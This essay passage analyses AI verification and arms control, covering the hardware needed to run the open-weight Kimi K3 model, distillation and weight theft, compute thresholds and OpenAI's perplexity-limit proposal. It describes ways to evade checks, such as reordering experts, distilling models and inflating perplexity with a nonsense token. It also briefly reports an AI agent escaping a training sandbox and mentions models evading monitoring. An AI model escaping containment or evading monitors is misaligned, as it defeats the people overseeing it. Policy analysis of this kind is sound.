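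Running one copy takes a cupboard-sized rack of hardware that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Most amateurs can't afford that, but a state or a rich criminal group easily can. Running a thousand copies takes a large data centre, with power lines and cooling equipment visible in satellite images. Inspectors could therefore look for chips, which they can count, rather than files.

However, an attacker may need far fewer than a thousand copies, because one server can handle many conversations at once. If each copy supported 32 agents, the number Shou's team used, a thousand agents would need 32 servers, with 256 chips in total and about 450 kilowatts of power. The servers would fit in one room of an ordinary data centre, and from outside they would look like any other company's AI service.

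It is even possible to run K3 without AI chips, though slowly. For each token, the computer has to read the 104 billion active parameters, or about 52 gigabytes. Suppose a server has two terabytes of ordinary memory that can deliver 500 gigabytes a second:

500 ÷ 52 ≈ 10 tokens per second

At that speed, this server would take more than a day to write a million tokens. That makes it poorly suited to a long attack but adequate for someone who wanted advice on a single flaw.

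A state could also use K3 without owning any hardware. On the day the weights came out, seven companies were already selling access to it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, mostly at $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. Inspectors at the state's own data centres would find nothing. The hosting company's records of the work might help investigators, but only if the company keeps them and the state has not hidden behind an innocent-looking customer.

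### What a model gives away when someone uses it

Using an exploit risks exposing it, which is how Google obtained part of the Coruna kit. Using a model is much less likely to give an enemy a copy of it. An attacker who runs K3 on his own server sends out only its output, such as commands and exploits. The victim may capture those and patch the flaws, but K3's weights stay on the server.

A developer can copy many of a stronger model's skills without seeing its weights. In *distillation*, the developer sends the stronger model a large number of questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. The developer still needs chips and a capable model to start from, and can copy only what appears in the answers.

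On 22 July, the White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of covertly copying Anthropic's most advanced model to build K3 (AFP, *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*, 2026). The model was Claude Fable 5, and the alleged method was large-scale distillation (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). Researchers objected that there was no evidence for the claim, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, 2026).

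By Raschka's chronology, Fable 5 became available around 9 June, only five weeks before K3. Moonshot could therefore have used Fable 5's answers late in K3's training, but probably not for most of it. It might also have distilled older models.

The Decoder suggested that distillation may explain why K3 was so much weaker at exploits than at other work. That is plausible, because public versions of closed models often decline hacking tasks, and a developer can't copy answers that a model doesn't give. In one of Moonshot's programming tests, which includes security work, Fable 5 refused or switched to a fallback in 14 of 80 tasks. But K3 could have been weak at exploits for other reasons, such as too little practice. K3.1 Pro's improvement shows that a developer can close much of the gap with further training.

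Stealing the weights would give the thief the whole model, including abilities the developer's safeguards hide from customers. (The headlines about Moonshot "stealing" referred to Fable 5's answers, not its weights.) As with EternalBlue, counting the owner's files would not reveal the theft. But the NSA could warn Microsoft about EternalBlue, whereas nobody can patch a stolen model. Anthropic could only help defenders fix the flaws the model was likely to find.

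The size of a model's weights gives their owner some protection against theft that an exploit's owner lacks. A file as large as K3's takes about three and a half hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the developer limited outgoing traffic from the servers that hold the weights to one megabit per second, sending the file would take 144 days, while a 100-kilobyte exploit would take less than a second. The limit would not stop an insider who could copy the weights to a portable drive, as Peter Williams did with Trenchant's tools. A two-terabyte drive would hold all of K3. The thief would then need a server to run the model, whereas a stolen exploit works from any laptop.

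### Could an inspector recognise K3?

An unaltered copy is easy to recognise because its cryptographic fingerprint matches that of the published weights, but changing even a single parameter breaks the match.

Most serious users would change more than one. *Fine-tuning*, or further training on a narrower set of examples, slightly alters many of the weights. Compression rounds them to fewer possible values. Storing K3's weights in two bits instead of four would cut the file to roughly 800 gigabytes, at some cost in quality, and would change most of the stored numbers. The fingerprint would fail in both cases, so the inspector would have to compare the numbers themselves:

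similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here *a* and *b* are matching blocks of weights from the two models. The top line multiplies each pair of numbers and adds up the results, and the bottom line corrects for their overall size. Identical blocks score 1. Unrelated blocks of *n* numbers typically score within about 1/√*n* of zero, which is 0.001 for a million numbers. A lightly fine-tuned copy should score close to 1 and a compressed one somewhat lower, but both would score far above unrelated blocks.

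An owner could try to defeat this test by reordering the experts. The model would give the same answers, but the blocks would no longer line up. A patient inspector could try to match them up again. Distillation would hide the model's origin much better, because the new model has its own weights, which need not resemble the old ones at all.

The inspector also needs access to the weights, and the owner of a secret model would fear that the inspector might copy them. Unlike an exploit, a model is just as useful after an inspector has seen it, but a copy would give the rival an equally good model. To reduce this risk, the two sides could run an agreed comparison program on the owner's server and let the inspector take away only the score. K3 doesn't need this protection because anyone can already copy its weights.

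None of this helps if the state shows her the wrong server. An encrypted copy of K3 on a disk looks like 1.56 terabytes of random data, which could equally be a company's encrypted backups.

An inspector could identify a model correctly and still misjudge what it can do. K3.1 Pro started from K3's weights, so a comparison would probably show that the two are closely related. But an inspector who recorded K3.1 Pro as "a version of K3" and looked up K3's result on Moonshot's exploit test would have expected K3.1 Pro to solve a third of the tasks, when it solved four-fifths.

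## Compute thresholds and perplexity: numbers proposed for limiting AI

An inspector who has identified a model can test it, but the score depends on how hard the testers try. A limit might instead use *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, or *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text (lower is better). Exploits have no equivalent measure, because neither the time spent writing an exploit nor its file size shows what it can do.

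### The European threshold

The European Union's AI Act already includes a training compute threshold. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold, or of learning that a model will cross it. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft.

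The threshold is a presumption, not a ceiling, so a developer may train a model ten times larger and sell it. A developer can also argue that its model doesn't pose the risks the Act is concerned with. The Commission can put a smaller model in the same class on other grounds, such as its number of users, and can change the threshold. A badly chosen number therefore does limited harm in the EU, but it would matter much more in a treaty that banned every training run above 10^25 FLOP.

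### Estimating a training run

The usual estimate for a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here *C* is the training compute, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens needs

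6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

which is just above the European line.

Even this simple formula needs a rule for which parameters to count. Kimi K3 uses only about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token. If *N* means the active parameters, K3 would cross the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens. If *N* means all the parameters, the compute estimate is about 27 times as high. The formula also covers only *pretraining*, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict a huge amount of text. Under the AI Act's recitals, the total should also include the computing used for later stages, such as fine-tuning, and for generating artificial training data.

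Suppose, for illustration, that training methods become three times as efficient in a year. A developer could then train an equally capable model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. Baker suggests updating any compute threshold as algorithms improve so that it still covers high-risk models.

According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, far less than outsiders had estimated. Some of these models were among the most capable in the world. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. If Anthropic's figure covers every stage of training, most of its 2026 models don't meet that definition.

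### Ability that the compute total misses

Compute was a better guide when developers improved their models mainly by scaling up pretraining. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that this required scarce chips and energy, which regulators could track. Researchers had also found "scaling laws" that roughly predicted a model's capabilities from the resources used to train it, so governments could prepare.

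Developers now put much more effort into *reinforcement learning*, in which a pretrained model attempts tasks such as maths problems, and the training program strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* credits it with dramatic improvements in reasoning in OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5. A rule that covers all of training would count the compute used in this stage. But an operation used for reinforcement learning may add more or less ability than one used for pretraining, so two models with the same total compute can differ greatly in ability.

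Distillation weakens the link further. A developer that trains its model on a stronger model's answers benefits from the computing that went into the stronger model, but an inspector who added up the developer's own chip use would not count that computing.

Computation at the time of use doesn't appear in the training total at all, although a larger token budget can make the same model much better at hacking. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so for the model with 100 billion parameters a budget of 50 million tokens costs

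50 million × 2 × 10^11 = 10^19 FLOP

That is less than a millionth of the compute used to train it. A large compute total is therefore decent evidence that a model is capable, but a small one does little to show that the model is harmless.

### The footprint of a training run

The great advantage of compute is that large amounts of it need chips, electricity and buildings. Take the run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each of which can do about 10^15 operations a second. In practice a training run might achieve 40 percent of that:

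10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second

At that speed the run takes 3 million seconds, or about 35 days. The servers draw roughly 13 megawatts, not counting cooling. A satellite can photograph a building of that size, the chipmaker knows how many chips it has sold, and the power company knows how much electricity the building uses. This kind of evidence would not help investigators find the six GRU officers named in the NotPetya indictment.

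Baker thinks that, with preparation, verifying rules on runs like this would be no harder than problems states have already managed in nuclear arms control. By his rough calculations, inspecting AI chips in data centres would cost about as much as inspecting nuclear material, or less. The most important preparation is to develop a secure way to check what the chips have done without exposing their owner's data.

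He also describes how the nuclear inspection system of the 1970s and 1980s concentrated on facilities that states had declared and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections. This failure seems just as relevant, because a state could let inspectors into its known data centres and train a model in an undeclared one.

A developer could hide an undeclared site more easily by using fewer chips and taking longer. A thousand chips could finish the same run in 350 days while drawing only 1.3 megawatts. The developer could also divide the work among several sites, or rent chips in a country that has not joined the treaty.

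More efficient training methods eventually remove the advantage. If methods did improve threefold every year, after five years reaching the same ability would take 243 times less compute, or about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. A hundred H100s in one room could do that in two weeks. Negotiators could keep lowering the threshold to match, but the treaty would then cover thousands of ordinary companies and universities, and the runs would be too small to detect.

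The footprint also comes from training, not from the finished model. Once a state has the weights, it can delete the logs and reuse the chips.

### A US-Chinese agreement to declare large runs

Daley works through a deliberately demanding case in which the United States and China agree to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation on specified chips. They ban undeclared or unmonitored runs of that size. Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large data centres keep records that nobody can alter unnoticed. A joint secretariat compares selected records with lists of chips and asks for access to a site if the evidence suggests cheating.

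The agreement would let each side train models as large as it liked, but the other would have some warning. Daley thinks this is plausible if both countries fear surprise and neither expects a small lead to become permanent. A country that expects a permanent lead would have little reason to warn its rival. The two governments would also need help from other countries that host the chips.

Daley mainly argues that the verification problems make one another worse. Coe and Vaynman had already pointed out that inspections reveal secrets as well as cheating. Daley adds that limiting what inspectors see leaves doubts, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand closer inspection. Better AI tools don't resolve this, because they help analysts find more violations and secrets in the same records.

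If China learned only the total FLOP that an American data centre used in a month, it couldn't tell whether the chips had trained one large model or served a million customers. Hourly records for every chip would make it much harder to disguise a large training run, but they would also show how often the run had crashed, how efficiently the developer used its hardware, and roughly when to expect the next model.

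This is a serious difficulty, though Daley doesn't show that it can't be solved. New START's inspectors counted re-entry vehicles under covers that hid their design. A chip that certified only the size of a training run could be a similar compromise, if each government trusted hardware that the other country's companies may have designed.

### OpenAI's proposal

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which he proposed perplexity as a measure that AI developers could share when setting safety standards and gave OpenAI's own figures. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, went further and said they want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability.

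*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a plan in which the limits could loosen as safety methods and people's abilities improve. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. OpenAI proposes that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. It argues that shared rules are needed because caution is expensive. In September, it had paused training and testing of its best models after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox. But the proposal gives no figure for the first limit, and doesn't specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

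### How perplexity works

A language model gives every possible next word a probability. To measure its perplexity, testers show it text that it has never seen and note the probability it gave to each word that actually came next. (Real models predict tokens, but words make the example easier.) Suppose the text is "the pumps stopped suddenly" and the model gave these words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Then

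perplexity = (1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 × 1/4)^(−1/4) = 256^(1/4) = 4

On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. A better model might have given the same words probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, for a perplexity of about 2.8.

Researchers usually quote the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they call *log-perplexity* or *loss*. The two models in the example have losses of 1.39 and 1.04. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists some of OpenAI's figures: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms per token, the perplexity of OpenAI's models fell from about 2.7 equally likely choices to 2.1. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70.

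Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute. If a developer learns to train an equally good predictor with a third of the computing, the compute total falls but the perplexity stays the same. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) quotes a similar comment by Tenobrus, a researcher at the evaluation group METR.

Pretraining loss has also been changing quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken nearly three years at the old rate but takes less than five months at the new one, which leaves little time to negotiate the next limit.

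Developers' figures are not yet comparable. OpenAI tests its models on a fixed sample of its own code, which it is unlikely to give to a competitor. The figures also depend on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models each give the word "waterworks" a probability of 1/16, but one treats it as a single token and the other as two tokens with a probability of 1/4 each. Their losses per token are 2.77 and 1.39, although their predictions are equally good. Dividing the total loss by the word's ten letters instead gives 0.277 for both models, so this problem is fairly easy to fix. Agreeing on a test text is harder, because a developer that knows the text in advance can train on it.

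### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed Pachocki's figures and published Anthropic's own, but he thinks loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

One is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Faisal gives Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests:

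| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A ban on models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is more capable. thezvi noticed that GPT-5.2's loss was close to GPT-4's, although almost three years separate the two models. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss indicates the least it can do, not the most.

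In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 to estimate how much progress a cap on perplexity would fail to prevent. Perplexity and release date together predicted the models' capability scores well. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year. A cap might therefore halve the rate of progress at most, which would still be a substantial effect. Ivanov doubts that this result will carry over neatly to closed models, especially if a cap gave developers a reason to look for improvements elsewhere.

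Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can make the loss look worse without weakening the model. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises his view that this would require almost no resources. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z but could be highly capable in every other way.

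A developer could use a subtler trick and train a model to reserve a tenth of its probability for a nonsense word that never appears. Every real word then gets nine-tenths of its former probability, and the loss rises by −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. On OpenAI's scale, this would move a model from 0.76 to 0.865, close to GPT-4.5. Its ranking of the real words would not change. An inspector with the weights could discover this and correct for it, but a developer could probably find other tricks that are harder to detect.

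Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the settings in which a model practices tasks, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Alongside loss, he would track a model's ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors based at the companies would check the figures. Together these would cover much that loss doesn't measure. But testing a finished model brings back the problem of elicitation, and a government might accept resident auditors at a private company more readily than at a secret military laboratory.

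### Does either number resemble yield?

A bomb's yield is a physical property that a rival can estimate from the tremor of an underground test. Fujimoto and Benz argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) that nuclear verification works because experts can check physical measurements against objective standards. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, for example, inspectors used neutron readings to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable way to detect what harm an AI system might do.

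Training compute is a physical quantity too, and an outsider can sometimes estimate it from chips and power. But it measures what goes into a model, so it is more like the amount of uranium an enrichment plant has processed than the size of an explosion. It is also a less reliable measure than uranium, because physics sets a minimum amount of uranium for a bomb, whereas nobody knows the minimum compute for a given ability, and the amount developers need keeps falling.

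Perplexity is closer to a bomb's yield in one respect, because it measures the model itself. But a rival can't observe it from outside, and further training can make a model much more dangerous without changing its pretraining loss. A nuclear tester can also disguise a bomb's yield by setting the bomb off in a large underground cavity that muffles the tremor. Digging the cavity is slow and expensive, though, while disguising a model's perplexity would cost almost nothing if Kaplan is right.

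Compute and perplexity are even more weakly related to damage. No formula converts FLOP or perplexity into the number of pumps an attack would stop, in the way the cube-root rule converts kilotons into a distance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, said of OpenAI's graph that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Even if somebody had, the harm would still depend on whether the waterworks had patched its gateway.

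A number can be as inaccurate as New START's rule for bombers and still be useful, but it has to mean roughly the same thing from one year to the next. A compute threshold doesn't, so it is unsuitable as a permanent cap. It works reasonably well for choosing which models to examine, which is how the EU uses it, as long as somebody keeps adjusting it. Perplexity could help developers that want to slow down together and will let auditors see their models, but rival states could easily falsify their figures and would struggle to check each other's.
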